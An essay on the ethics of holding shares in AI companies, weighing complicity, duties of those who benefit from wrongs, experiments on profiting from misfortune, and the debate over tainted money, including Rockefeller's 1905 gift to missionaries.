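First-round investors have the least room to dispute that they contributed to what a company does. Their usual defence, which Tallinn uses about Anthropic, is that others would have invested instead. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, that makes the money a potentially essential contribution, meaning that the company would have needed it only if other investors had stayed away. But a first-round investor with a record of funding AI safety also lends the company a reputation, which is harder to get elsewhere. Tallinn accepts that being able to point to such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round,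 partly to avoid signalling that another AI lab was a good idea.

Selling the shares later does not undo any of this. The company has spent the money, and Lepora and Goodin consider an irreversible contribution worse. But on Sandbu's account, the company no longer represents the seller, so it does not commit later wrongs on the seller's behalf. An early investor who sold out in 2026 might therefore bear no responsibility for Anthropic's next model on Sandbu's account, but still bear some on Lepora and Goodin's.

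An employee's complicity depends more on their work than on their shares. Lawson discusses Kutz's example of a firm that makes land mines and sells them in poor countries. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, perhaps by stressing how destructive they are, and so must treat selling them as worthwhile. The engineer has to make them work. The shipping clerk only has to make sure the packages arrive. All three take part, but Lawson thinks people are more responsible the more their job forces them to treat the firm's goal as their own. By this standard, a researcher who trains an AI company's most powerful models is at least as responsible as the engineer, while a cook in the company's canteen is less responsible than the clerk.

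Safety researchers are a hard case because their job is to make the models less dangerous, but a company also needs them to release its models at all. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for, and a safety researcher's role may well do so. Yet if the company's wrong is taking too few precautions, a researcher who adds precautions reduces that wrong. Whether the researcher is complicit depends on whether their work does more to make the models safer or to help the company release them. Unvested shares don't settle that question, but they give researchers a reason to stay even after it becomes clear that they are complicit.

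A foundation that receives shares as a gift pays the company nothing, and someone else made the contribution to the company earlier. Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit is somewhat less detached, because the couple bought the shares from Anthropic before moving them into it. The OpenAI Foundation is even less of an innocent recipient. It appoints OpenAI's board, so if the company does wrong, the foundation looks more like a principal in the wrong.

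### Owning the shares and rejecting the aim

The accounts disagree most about a shareholder who wishes the company would stop. An example is a donor who buys Nvidia and Google shares on the market as a mission hedge, hopes AI progress is slow, and plans to spend any profits on AI safety.

For Lepora and Goodin, knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in. The donor's wishes remove the extra blame for shared purpose, so the remaining blame depends on how much the purchase helped the companies. If it gave them almost no help, the donor bears almost no blame. The same wishes would do little to excuse a reluctant first-round investor, because the company could buy computers with that investor's money as easily as with anyone else's.

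In Kutz's theory, whether the donor is complicit depends on what they intend. An employee who dislikes the company's goal still intends to do part of its work. The mission hedger does none of that work and does not need the company to act any differently because of the purchase. Kutz allows that an intention to take part can be implicit in how people behave, or would behave, so one could ask how the donor would vote as a shareholder. A donor who would back a plan to raise profits by cutting safety tests has joined the project, whatever they say about AI, while one who would vote against it at a cost to their own portfolio has a good claim not to have joined.

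On Sandbu's account, the donor is complicit whatever they wish or intend, because the managers act for all the shareholders, including those who disapprove. It seems odd, though, for a company to act on behalf of someone who is trying to defeat it. The donor could also reply that buying a share is like placing a bet. Sandbu would presumably answer that the donor can bet without owning shares, for example through financial contracts that track the share price but give their owner no claim on the company. If the donor could hedge just as cheaply that way, they could meet Sandbu's objection at little cost. They would still face the charge of benefiting from wrongdoing.

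### When the company gets none of the money

The most common reply to the charge of complicity is that buying listed shares doesn't fund the company. In *Ethical AI investments?*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one investor described selling shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The investor did not expect this to slow AI, but did not want to "invest in the end of humanity". A commenter answered that owning shares has almost no effect on what a company can do, and that buying a computer containing Nvidia products helps Nvidia far more. Paying for Claude every month likewise gives Anthropic more money than buying its shares from another investor, which gives it none. If complicity depends on contribution, many critics who use AI products are more complicit than some of the shareholders they criticise.

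Sandbu agrees that such buyers do not finance the company. One might argue that they still keep the market going, because first-round investors would pay less for shares they could never resell. Sandbu finds this absurd, because it would make people who bought newly issued BP shares decades ago more responsible for the 2010 oil spill than those who owned BP at the time. But the conclusion is not absurd for a young AI company. Whoever paid for Anthropic's first computers seems more responsible for what it became than someone who bought ten shares last week. The BP example shows that funding cannot be the only source of responsibility, but it may still be one source.

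The effect on the company is not quite zero either. A higher share price lets a company raise more money from each new share it sells, buy other firms with its own stock, and offer staff more valuable pay. This matters more to a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power than to one with plenty of cash. By any estimate, a single small purchase has a tiny effect. Another commenter on the LessWrong thread objected that the same reasoning would excuse a vote for Hitler, since one vote is unlikely to decide an election. The comparison works only if buying a share, like voting, is a way of joining with others to bring about a result, and Kutz and Magdalena Smith disagree about whether it is.

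People who bought in Anthropic's IPO cannot use this defence, since most of their money did go to the company. They are closer to the donors in the assassination fund. An order for $1,000 of shares was about one 92-millionth of what Anthropic raised, and the sale would have gone ahead without it. Anyone who thinks each donor is complicit needs to explain why the IPO buyer is not. The best available answer is that the donors wanted a murder, whereas most IPO buyers wanted a return.

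### Index funds and living in society

People who call for divestment often make an exception for index funds. One commenter on a 2024 EA Forum post about a possible crash in AI shares urged AI safety donors to sell any they held, but said that avoiding funds that track the whole market was probably too much. The commenter argued that holding such funds is a neutral position on AI, because AI companies make up less of the fund if they do badly. The commenter also argued that AI companies are part of society, which nobody can leave altogether, and compared holding these funds to a vegan accepting letters from a postal worker who eats meat.

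Another commenter replied that the main American index was far from neutral. A portfolio with 95% in AI shares, if left alone, would also hold a smaller proportion of AI after those shares fell, but nobody would call it neutral. A neutral saver would have to avoid any gain from AI companies, and perhaps even bet against them, to offset what everyone gains when AI makes the economy more productive. The commenter added that some much more neutral investments were easy to buy.

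The two were using "neutral" in different senses. An index fund does not favour AI companies over others of the same size, but its savers still own part of them. Complicity concerns what people own and support, so the reply is the better argument. The vegan comparison does not help much either, since the vegan has no stake in a slaughterhouse.

Still, the exception has some merit when leaving is costly or impossible. According to the original post, AI companies might grow from 5% of the index to more than half if AI transforms the economy. A saver who left out AI shares could then retire on about half as much as one who held the whole index. Some savers have no choice. Magdalena Smith notes that trustees often choose the manager of a pension scheme, that members may be unable to find out what it owns, and that Singapore requires its citizens to put part of their pay into a state fund. Kutz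 treats fund managers as the savers' representatives, but it is hard to see how a manager can represent someone who did not choose them and cannot identify them. A teacher in such a scheme is not complicit in any meaningful sense. A well-paid engineer who could take ten minutes to switch to a fund without AI companies has a weaker excuse, though the engineer's contribution is still tiny.

### Holders who could use a vote

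Shareholders sometimes defend their position by saying that they can restrain the company from inside. Having a vote is no defence for someone who never uses it. Sandbu argues that shareholders who know of a company's wrongdoing may have a duty either to sell their shares or to use their votes and influence to push the company away from it, even if they lose money by doing so.

Shareholder votes often have little effect, however. American boards do not generally have to carry out shareholder resolutions, and large funds often vote as a consultant recommends. An ordinary buyer who claims to be restraining Anthropic by voting is mistaken, because the founders can outvote everyone else on most matters.

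Sandbu counts powerlessness as a mitigating factor, so shareholders' lack of a say, which defeats this defence, also makes them less culpable. It excuses them less if they knew before buying that they would have no say. Early investors had more influence than a million small shareholders have now, because a company that needs money will consider investors' conditions. Before investing, they could have asked for a binding promise to pause at some level of danger.

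## Benefiting from a danger one opposes

Someone who buys Google shares from another investor may contribute almost nothing to what Google does, but still profits if Google endangers people and prospers. Critics can therefore object to the gain itself. They treat the shareholder as a *beneficiary*, someone who gains from a wrong whether or not they took part in it, and think beneficiaries should not simply keep what they gained.

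### What beneficiaries owe to victims

Daniel Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, tests this idea with a story about two hedges. A woman leaves a gardener £1,000 and a note asking for her hedge to be cut into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge while the neighbour is on holiday. The neighbour had meant to order a peacock from the same gardener at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. Butt thinks that if the enemy cannot pay, the neighbour should give the woman £1,000.

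This applies the *beneficiary principle*, which holds that people can owe something to the victims of a wrong merely because they gained from it. The neighbour did nothing wrong by receiving the peacock, but Butt thinks that choosing to keep it for nothing is inconsistent with condemning what the enemy did. Suppose a bully steals a child's ball and throws it over a fence. The man on the other side tells the child that the theft was wrong and he wishes it hadn't happened, but he won't give the ball back. A shareholder who accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives but keeps the profits looks rather like this man.

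Beneficiaries owe the victim no more than the victim lost, and paying should not leave them worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

Butt reports that audiences disagree about the hedge story. Robert Fullinwider, who devised an earlier version, used it to argue that the neighbour owes nothing. Many people think that nobody can incur a debt without choosing to, and it would be alarming if builders could repair houses uninvited and then send a bill. Butt's fallback is that the neighbour deserves blame for keeping the money, even if no court should enforce payment. This objection is a weak defence for most shareholders, who chose to buy their shares, but a better one for a teacher whose pension scheme bought them without asking.

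Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, ask for more than Butt does. In their main example, a man of 50 discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. If he can find the applicant who lost the place, he should pay that person the cash value of everything Harvard did for him. If a fire has destroyed the waiting list, so that any of 1,000 rejected applicants could be the victim, he should still give up the gain. If ten students got in through bribes but displaced only one applicant, all ten should give up their gains, even though one student's money would be enough to compensate the victim. The remaining money could pay for measures against bribery in the admissions office. Giving up such gains, to the victims or to another good use, is called *disgorgement*.

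People do not always owe something for a gain that follows a wrong. If someone flies a plane into a building, and two strangers meet while sheltering from the smoke in a bar and later make a fortune together, Goodin and Barry would let them keep it. Likewise, a couple who met at an AI company's launch party owe nobody anything for their marriage. Shareholders cannot claim that they owe nothing for their profits, because those profits come directly from the company's business.

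### When keeping the gain sustains the harm

Barry and Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* that an innocent beneficiary of a wrong has a duty to its victims only if keeping the gain *sustains* the harm. A beneficiary can sustain harm by holding something to which the victim has a claim. If Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, John goes without his car for as long as Susan keeps it. A beneficiary can also sustain harm by profiting from a practice that violates other people's claims. If a law firm unfairly favours men, a man promoted because of this owes something to the firm's women, even if no particular woman would have got the job.

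The duty ends when somebody settles the victim's claim. If Bill sells the car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, Susan can keep the money, although she only has it because of a theft. Barry and Wiens suspect that this case counts against the general duty to disgorge that Barry defends with Goodin. Susan also owes John nothing if he needs another car after the theft and happens to buy hers. An investor in burglar alarms and a firm that sells tools for testing AI models are in the same position, because they earn more when the danger grows but hold nothing that belongs to the victims.

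### Who should get the money

Tom Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, argues that money gained from a wrong need not go to the victims of that wrong. Suppose a thief takes equal sums from two people, gives the first victim's money to a stranger and spends the second's on wine. It would be unfair if the stranger had to compensate the first victim ahead of the second merely because the thief spent the second's money on wine. Parr regards a gain as morally tainted when the wrongdoer intended the beneficiary to have it. The beneficiary then has an extra reason to give it up, because it is bad for immoral plans to succeed.

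In *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, Duus-Otterström (2017) broadly agrees about immoral plans but thinks such plans give beneficiaries a reason to pay the particular people who were harmed. Suppose Ada steals $100 from Bob because she wants to hurt Bob and please Clare. If Clare gives the money to some other victim of theft, Ada has still succeeded in hurting Bob. Clare can defeat the whole plan only by returning the money to Bob.

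Even where there was no such plan, Duus-Otterström thinks resources should go where they would have been without the wrong. He calls this *weak restitution*. If Sam has a better-paid job only because a bribe kept Adam out of it, Sam should pass the extra income to Adam, although Adam never owned it. Sam's reason to do this can be slight, and the needs of someone much worse off than Adam could outweigh it.

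### Gains from a risk that has not come about

All these examples concern past wrongs, whereas shareholders in AI companies have made money from a danger that may never lead to harm. They might owe something even if it never does. If people have a right against grave risks, then exposing them to such risks is already a wrong, and some of the profits already come from it. Barry and Wiens treat the violation of a right as a wrongful harm even if it leaves the victim no worse off.

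Barry and Wiens's law firm example is the closest comparison. Suppose everyone has a claim to have AI companies take reasonable precautions, and one company earns more by skipping some. Its shareholders then profit from a practice that violates other people's claims. By Barry and Wiens's test, they sustain the violation if they keep the money and neither compensate anyone nor work to reform the practice. A shareholder who spends the profits campaigning for stricter safety laws might therefore already be fulfilling the duty.

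However, Barry and Wiens wrote this test for people who did not know about the wrong when they gained from it. They think a man who learns of the discrimination just as the firm offers him the promotion should refuse it, even if he is confident another man will get it instead. If he accepts, he should make greater sacrifices to put things right. This is awkward for risk-concerned holders, who knew about the danger when they bought their shares.

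It is also hard to say how much of the profit comes from the wrong. If building very powerful AI is itself wrong, most of an AI company's profit may be wrongful. But if the company's only wrong was skipping a test that would have lowered its value by 2%, someone with a $100,000 stake has gained about $2,000 from that wrong.

Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who is unsure whether a benefit came from a wrong could give up a share of it equal to the probability that it did. If the Harvard graduate thinks there is a 30% chance that a bribe got him in, and the education was worth $100,000 to him, he could give up $30,000. A shareholder who thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company acts wrongly could likewise give up 30% of the profits. This percentage is the chance that the company acts wrongly, not the chance of catastrophe. A shareholder who is certain that a company wrongs people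 by exposing them to a 1% risk of catastrophe would owe all the profits gained from exposing them to it.

The dispute about who should get the money matters less for AI, because the risk falls on everyone. AI safety work helps the people whom the company endangers. Weak restitution also supports spending the money on safety work, since a company that took proper precautions would have spent more of it that way. Malaria nets would be an acceptable use of the money on Parr's view, but buying them does nothing to reduce the danger that produced the profits.

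The Harvard graduate could still make amends at 50, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A shareholder who owes something for the risk therefore has to pay while extinction is still only a risk.

### The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan

Unlike the man with the ball, many risk-concerned holders are trying to stop the wrong. Miles Unterreiner considers such people in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, which begins with a scene from the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*. Tobacco spokesman Nick Naylor appears on television with anti-smoking campaigner Ron Goode and a 15-year-old boy who has cancer. Naylor accuses Goode of wanting the boy to die so that the campaign's budget will go up, and calls this "trafficking in human misery".

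Goode does make a living from the harm that tobacco causes. Unterreiner's paradox is that the people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes those who oppose it most. News organisations that attack an unjust president may gain more subscribers than any others. A patriotic film about hunting down terrorists may make its director rich because a real attack happened just before its release. Groups that study the dangers of AI are in a similar position to Goode, since they can expect more donations when the public is frightened.

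Unterreiner wants a theory that lets Goode keep his salary but still holds that profiting from injustice can be wrong, and argues that three existing theories cannot do both. The beneficiary principle permits too much. If a regime wipes out an ethnic group and gives its supporters gold made from the victims' belongings, the principle would let the supporters keep the gold because nobody is left to compensate. Parr's account also permits too much. Suppose a mobster leaves a criminal fortune to his granddaughter, but his lawyer embezzles it. Parr's account would let the lawyer keep the money because he thwarted the mobster's plan, yet he has no better right to it than the granddaughter had.

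The philosopher Avia Pasternak holds that people who choose to benefit from a wrong can owe more than they gained. Unterreiner agrees about the lawyer but thinks a duty this broad would also apply to Goode, because Goode could have taken a job in insurance.

Unterreiner proposes instead that the duty depends on why people acquire the gains and how they use them. In a variant of the case, a reporter finds a diary in which Goode celebrates each increase in teenage deaths because it will bring him a pay rise and a holiday in Cancún. He also hopes the tobacco company Philip Morris does not go bankrupt. Goode does the same work as before, just as voluntarily, but Unterreiner thinks this Goode acts wrongly and owes some of his gains to others, while the sincere Goode owes nothing.

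The argument relies on the *doctrine of double effect*, which says that causing harm as a side effect of pursuing something good can be permissible even when aiming at that harm would be wrong. For example, a pilot may be permitted to bomb a military depot knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die, but not to kill 100 civilians to spread terror. Intentions might also affect what people owe. Suppose B can prevent C from doing 12 units of damage to A only by first doing 7 units of damage to A. B owes A nothing for doing this to spare A, but Unterreiner thinks B owes A compensation for doing it out of spite, even though A is just as much better off.

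One could object that the Goode of the diary has a worse character but does not act any worse. The smokers he helps have no reason to care about his motives, and it is not obvious why they should have a claim on his salary. Unterreiner's point about how people use the money is more convincing. On this view, the wrong lies in enriching oneself with the gains, not in acquiring them. If the lawyer had given the fortune to an anti-corruption charity, he would still have stolen it but would not have enriched himself from the mobster's crimes. Unterreiner admits that it is hard to say which causes are good enough. One hard case would be a donation to a music charity at the lawyer's own children's school.

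### A donor who buys shares to fund safety work

Suppose a donor buys $1 million of AI shares to fund AI safety work. The shares rise to $3 million, and the donor gives all of it away. Even if the company acts wrongly, the donor does well by Unterreiner's standard, because they aimed to reduce the danger and kept nothing. Someone who gave away the $2 million profit and took back the original $1 million would do almost as well. Someone who gave away only $200,000 and bought a house with the rest would have to justify keeping $1.8 million of gains, even if they called the investment a mission hedge.

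The donor's position is still harder to defend than Goode's. Unterreiner uses a version of double effect that rules out achieving the good result by means of the bad one. The news organisations meet this condition, because they do not need the extra profits to criticise the president. But the donor pays for safety grants out of the profits, and bought the shares for that purpose. If profiting from a wrong is bad in itself, the donor has used something bad as a means to something good.

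The donor's best answer is that only personal enrichment is bad, so someone who gives everything away has not used anything bad as a means. But this defence depends on the donor actually giving the money away, not just intending to. A person who plans at 30 to give away a fortune may feel differently at 50, and few people leave a record that settles what they wanted, so a binding gift is much better evidence of intent than a plan.

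The founders of Anthropic have a weaker defence because they can revoke their pledges. Even if they honour them in full, each will keep about $4 billion, or 20% of a stake worth about $20 billion at the listing. They also run the company, so if it acts wrongly, giving away the profits would answer only part of the objection to their conduct.

This leaves open whether the donor's grants prevent more harm than the investment adds. The answer affects whether buying the shares was right overall, but someone could do more good than harm and still have no right to keep the profits.

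### Experiments on profiting from misfortune

Many people share Naylor's suspicion of anyone who stands to gain from other people's suffering. *Benefiting from Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) reports four online experiments designed to find out why. In each, participants read a short story about an investor and rated how wrong and blameworthy his actions were on a scale from 1 to 9.

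In the first experiment, 97 people read about a fund manager, Mr Green, who bought "catastrophe bonds". Some read that the bonds paid off because an earthquake struck a poor country, and the others read that they paid off because no earthquake happened. Although buying a bond cannot cause an earthquake, Green's average blame score was 4.33 when he gained from the earthquake and 2.35 when he gained from its absence.

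In the second experiment, 200 participants read about an investor who either bought a company's shares or *shorted* them, which means betting that the price will fall. Shorting scored 3.68 and buying scored 2.55. Whether the price then rose or fell made no significant difference, so participants were not just looking for someone to blame after a bad outcome.

Inbar and colleagues suspected that people blamed the investors for what they call "wicked desires", since someone who bets on an earthquake has a reason to hope for one. To test this, they told some of the 116 people in the third experiment that Green had bought hurricane bonds to protect his firm's other investments in the country, so the firm would make the same money with or without a hurricane. These participants blamed him less (2.26) than those who read that he was simply betting on a hurricane (4.78). Participants who read about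 the simple bet strongly believed that Green wanted the hurricane (7.35 out of 9), while those who read about the protected firm did not (2.72). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much influence they thought he had over the hurricane, so a belief that he could cause it does not explain the extra blame.

The last experiment, with 145 people, tested whether participants simply disliked Green. He bought bonds that would pay off after an earthquake and sold them the next day because his firm needed cash. Participants rated buying them 4.58 but selling them 3.35, about the same as buying or selling bonds that paid off if there was no earthquake. They had a lower opinion of his character, but they did not judge everything he did more harshly because of it. By the same reasoning, people who condemn someone for buying AI shares need not condemn that person for selling them.

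These average blame ratings are all below 5, the middle of the scale, so participants blamed the investors only mildly. The ratings cannot show whether the blame is fair, but they suggest that much of the hostility is about what investors seem to hope for rather than what they cause.

Grodeck, Xiao and Xue's *No Intention to Profit; No Repugnance?* reports online experiments in which more than 2,000 participants could pay to punish someone who profited from other people's bad luck without causing it. The misfortunes ranged from losing money in a game to dying in a road accident. Participants did punish the person who profited, but it made little difference whether that person had intended to profit. They also punished people whose profits came with good outcomes. Grodeck and colleagues conclude that people mainly dislike profit that depends on what happens to others.

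The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because a desire differs from an intention. Someone who inherits a bond that pays off after an earthquake did not intend to profit from one, but might still hope for an earthquake. But wicked desires cannot easily explain why people punish profits that come with good outcomes. The results are also a problem for Unterreiner's argument, which depends on readers judging the two Goodes differently because of their intentions. A donor who explains that the profits are for AI safety may not persuade many critics.

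People are also reluctant to profit from misfortune themselves. In *Explaining Reluctance to Benefit from Others' Misfortune* (Lelieveld, Inbar and Van Dijk, 2018), 104 students bet on whether another player would draw a winning marble. When the odds slightly favoured the player, 79% bet on a win. When the odds were slightly against the player, only 31% bet on a loss, and 57% still bet on a win. In later experiments, participants mistakenly felt that betting on a misfortune made it more likely. This feeling can be correct for AI shares, because buying new shares from an AI company helps fund more AI development, whereas buying a hurricane bond doesn't affect the weather.

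### How an AI share differs from a bet on catastrophe

The bonds that earned Mr Green the most blame were bets that a catastrophe would happen. An AI share pays off when AI succeeds commercially, and it would be worth nothing after human extinction. Even an accident that killed a few thousand people might drive away the company's customers and bring in stricter laws. In the second experiment, people blamed buying less than shorting, and the AI shareholder has bought. Someone who bet against AI companies because they were worried about AI might attract more blame than someone who owned the shares.

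Still, shareholders have a reason to hope for things that make a catastrophe more likely, even if they don't hope for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a share will be worth $80 if the companies slow down, and $300 if they race ahead and nothing goes wrong. Racing also brings a 10% chance of extinction, which would make the share worthless, so the share is worth $270 on average if the companies race. A shareholder who cared only about the money would want them to race as long as the chance of extinction was below about 73%.

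Some lesser harms would also raise the share price. If a new model replaces a million office workers, they lose their salaries, and the AI company gets part of what their employers save. Anyone who hopes for this in order to profit is much more like Mr Green when he bet on an earthquake.

Most shareholders who worry about AI risk have far stronger reasons to want the companies to slow down, including their own survival. A mission hedger is more like Green when he was protecting his firm, because the shares pay off when the donor's problem gets worse. But Green's firm ended up with the same amount of money either way, whereas the donor gets richer if AI advances quickly. The donor's grants may also do more good in that case, but that is no reason to want it, just as saving more lives in a year with many fires gives a fire brigade no reason to want fires. None of the four experiments by Inbar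 and colleagues included an investor who would gain from a disaster but would still much rather avoid it. If people blame investors for having wicked desires, they should judge such an investor leniently, provided they believe the investor would rather avoid the disaster.

### Giving up the gains

Critics who make this charge object to shareholders keeping their profits, so the obvious remedy is to give the profits up. Selling the shares isn't enough, because a holder who sells for reasons of conscience at a profit of $500,000 still has that money, even though they no longer have a financial reason to hope that the companies race.

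Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna went much further. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson told the New York Times that they had moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit. The couple gave up the stake's existing gains and any future ones well before the IPO, when they could not have known how large the future gains would be.

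If Anthropic acts wrongly, the transfer answers most of the charge that the couple benefit from its wrongdoing. On Unterreiner's view, little is left to object to, since they are not enriching themselves. Goodin and Barry would also want beneficiaries to give up wrongful gains, even before anyone had worked out who should receive them. For Butt and Duus-Otterström, however, it matters where the money goes. The people whom Anthropic exposes to risk benefit if the nonprofit spends it on reducing the danger from AI, but much less if the nonprofit spends it on something else or holds the shares for decades. Outsiders cannot check how the money is used while the nonprofit remains undisclosed.

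The couple launched a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, as Transformer notes. They also formed Coefficient Giving, which according to AsiaOne has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal rights and AI safety. This record makes it more likely that the Anthropic money will do some good, but it does not show which cause will get the money.

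Giving away shares can still leave the donor with some benefit. Someone who gives away $1 million of shares and saves $300,000 in tax would have to give away the $300,000 too to gain nothing. Donors who decide how a nonprofit spends its money also keep some power and prestige. Calling that personal enrichment would be harsh if the money goes to a good cause, but it is a reason to prefer a nonprofit the donor does not control.

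Disgorgement also does not undo what the couple contributed to Anthropic as first-round investors. The nonprofit now has the couple's financial interest in Anthropic's success, and charities have to decide for themselves whether to accept such gifts.

Ordinary savers can disgorge their gains at much lower cost. Suppose a teacher's pension has gained $6,000 from AI companies, and the teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that those companies act wrongly. By Goodin and Barry's method, the teacher could give $3,000 to AI safety work and keep the pension as it is.

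## Tainted money and the charities offered it

Suppose a businessman made $1 million in 1920 by selling a tonic he knew to be poisonous. His firm later compensated every victim's family in full out of other money. In 2026 his great-granddaughter inherits the $1 million and gives all of it to a children's hospital. She took no part in the poisonings, so she is not complicit. She keeps none of the gain and nobody has an unpaid claim on it, so by Barry and Wiens's test neither she nor the hospital owes anyone anything. If the hospital's trustees still hesitate to accept the money, they are worried about *moral taint*, a stain said to attach to people or money through association with a wrong, whether or not they contributed to it.

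Charities offered money from shares in AI companies now have to decide whether to worry about profiting from them. An Anthropic engineer who gives $1 million of shares to a charity has answered much of the objection to benefiting from them, but the charity then owns them.

### Tainted people

Philosophers have written more about tainted people than about tainted money. *Feeling Responsible* (2024) describes a fictional schoolgirl, Martha, who learns about the atomic bombing of Japan in history class. Her parents then tell her that her late grandfather was an engineer on the Manhattan Project, and that the project could not have succeeded without him. Martha knows she is not to blame and isn't sure that he was, but she still feels uncomfortable.

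Philosophers including Marina Oshana and Anthony Appiah use the idea of taint for such cases. On this view, what our relatives or associates do can mar our own moral record, personality or state of mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a tainted person is responsible for anything. Oshana and several others explain the feeling in terms of guilt or shame, but *Feeling Responsible* calls it regret, because guilt and shame suggest that Martha is at fault. Her regret is more personal than a stranger's because it concerns her grandfather. It also differs from the regret of a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own, because Martha did nothing at all. The feeling is reasonable and may lead her to ask whether she should do something about the harm, but it does not mean that she must.

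This kind of taint does not describe most AI shareholders well. *Feeling Responsible* contrasts an athlete whose teammates turn out to be doping with someone who buys cocaine. Belonging to a team does not involve cheating, but violence in the drug trade is a predictable result of what the buyer wants. Most people who buy AI shares want the companies to succeed in selling more powerful systems. If selling those systems is what endangers everyone, these shareholders are more like the cocaine buyer, and their critics can make stronger charges than taint. The engineer's daughter and a hospital that receives the engineer's money are more like the athlete.

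Money can't form relationships or make moral choices, so if taint spreads through relationships, money can be tainted only in the sense that accepting it ties the recipient to the donor.

### Experiments on dirty money

Many people nevertheless react as if the money itself were tainted. In an experiment described by Anwar (2013), in *People care about source of money, attach less value to 'tainted' wealth*, the psychologist Jennifer Stellar and the sociologist Robb Willer offered 59 college-age participants the chance to enter a raffle for $50. They told one group that the prize came from the retailer Target, and the other that it came from Walmart, describing a lawsuit that accused Walmart of failing to meet international labour standards. Participants could enter up to 70 tickets each, but had to write their name and contact details on every one. The Walmart group filled out fewer tickets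 and thought that $50 would buy fewer of eight items, such as a gallon of milk or a Snickers bar.

In a second experiment, 140 adults could earn extra money from Walmart by sorting words into categories. Half of them first recalled good deeds they had done, and these participants did more of the work. Stellar and Willer argue in *The Corruption of Value* that immoral money threatens people's view of themselves as moral. The threat is weaker for someone who has just been thinking about their own good deeds.

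Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman ran eight experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on how people feel about stolen money. Medical Xpress (2016) describes the three main scenarios. In the first, a thief offers the participant the stolen money. In the second, someone who found it makes the offer. In the third, the thief keeps the stolen money in his pocket and offers the same amount of honest money from his desk. People were much less likely to want the stolen money, whether the sum was large or small and whether or not taking it was likely to get them into trouble.

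Children react similarly. *Kids place moral value on money* (Wadley, 2021) reports six experiments with more than 300 children aged five to nine. The children preferred a clean dollar from a bad person to a stolen dollar from someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Whether there is a reason behind the feeling

Some of the aversion to tainted money is a mistake. Fifty dollars from Walmart buys as much milk as fifty dollars from Target, and remembering one's own good deeds doesn't help Walmart's workers. The reaction also resembles a fear of germs. *Immorally obtained principal increases investors’ risk preference* cites research in which students would not wear an evil person's shirt and people washed their hands longer after holding a photograph of a wrongdoer's hands.

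But some of the reluctance makes sense. Leaving a Walmart raffle ticket blank could be a small protest. Stolen money has a victim who wants it back, so even someone who would rather not deal with a thief has a good reason to prefer the money in the thief's desk to the money in his pocket.

Unlike stolen money, AI profits were not taken from anyone in particular. Suppose the engineer sells the $1 million of shares to a nurses' pension fund and gives the cash to a charity. The charity receives what used to be the nurses' savings. If taint stayed with the assets themselves, the charity would have clean money and the nurses' fund would hold the tainted shares. A critic who thinks the gift is tainted must therefore object to how the engineer became rich. That objection is about the engineer's complicity or gains, and it doesn't need a separate idea of dirty money.

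Tasimi and Gelman also asked people what they would do with tainted money, and Medical Xpress reports that participants wanted to give it to charity. Giving a charity money that really was unclean would harm it, so participants seem to have thought that a good use could make up for a bad history. *The Dilemma of Dirty Money*, a review of the research, describes people as torn because they see such money as both good and bad. In *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022) tested whether people settle this conflict by weighing how wrong it would be to accept the money against the benefits. If they do, a large enough benefit can outweigh the taint.

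### Rockefeller's gift to the missionaries

The best-known dispute about tainted money began in March 1905, when the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions announced a $100,000 gift from John D. Rockefeller, the head of Standard Oil. The Board ran overseas missions for the Congregational churches, and most of the money was for schools and colleges in Asia and the Balkans. Few people doubted that Standard Oil had behaved badly. A historian writing in The Conversation says that Rockefeller moved the company's freight to railways he secretly controlled, which drove rival railways out of business and their employees out of work.

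The Board's most prominent critic was Washington Gladden, a 69-year-old pastor from Columbus, Ohio. Gladden was a leader of the Social Gospel movement, which wanted to reorganise business and society on Christian principles, and had recently become the denomination's moderator, a largely symbolic post. "We do not want this man's money," he told his congregation (Conley, 1969, *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?*). Dozens of ministers protested too. One of them, Myron Dudley, hoped that complaints would overwhelm the Board until it returned "to that man his unrighteous gains".

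The gift's defenders made several arguments. A subcommittee of the Board said that "before gifts are received the responsibility is not ours". Graham Taylor, a Chicago minister and social reformer, thought money could be separated from the person who had acquired it. *The Outlook*, a religious newspaper, warned that rich people would stop giving if charities investigated their lives. An anonymous letter writer argued that it was better for the missionaries to have the money than for Rockefeller to keep it and put it to worse use. *The Washington Post* similarly argued that the money would do more good if the Board spent it than if the Board refused it (Libson, *Faith in Money*, 2016).

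The subcommittee's argument soon looked much weaker. It emerged in April that the Board had been asking Rockefeller for money for at least two years. The Board had spent about half of the gift before the public heard about it. James Barton, the official who had sought the money, appeared at first to deny having done so, and later said the press had misquoted him.

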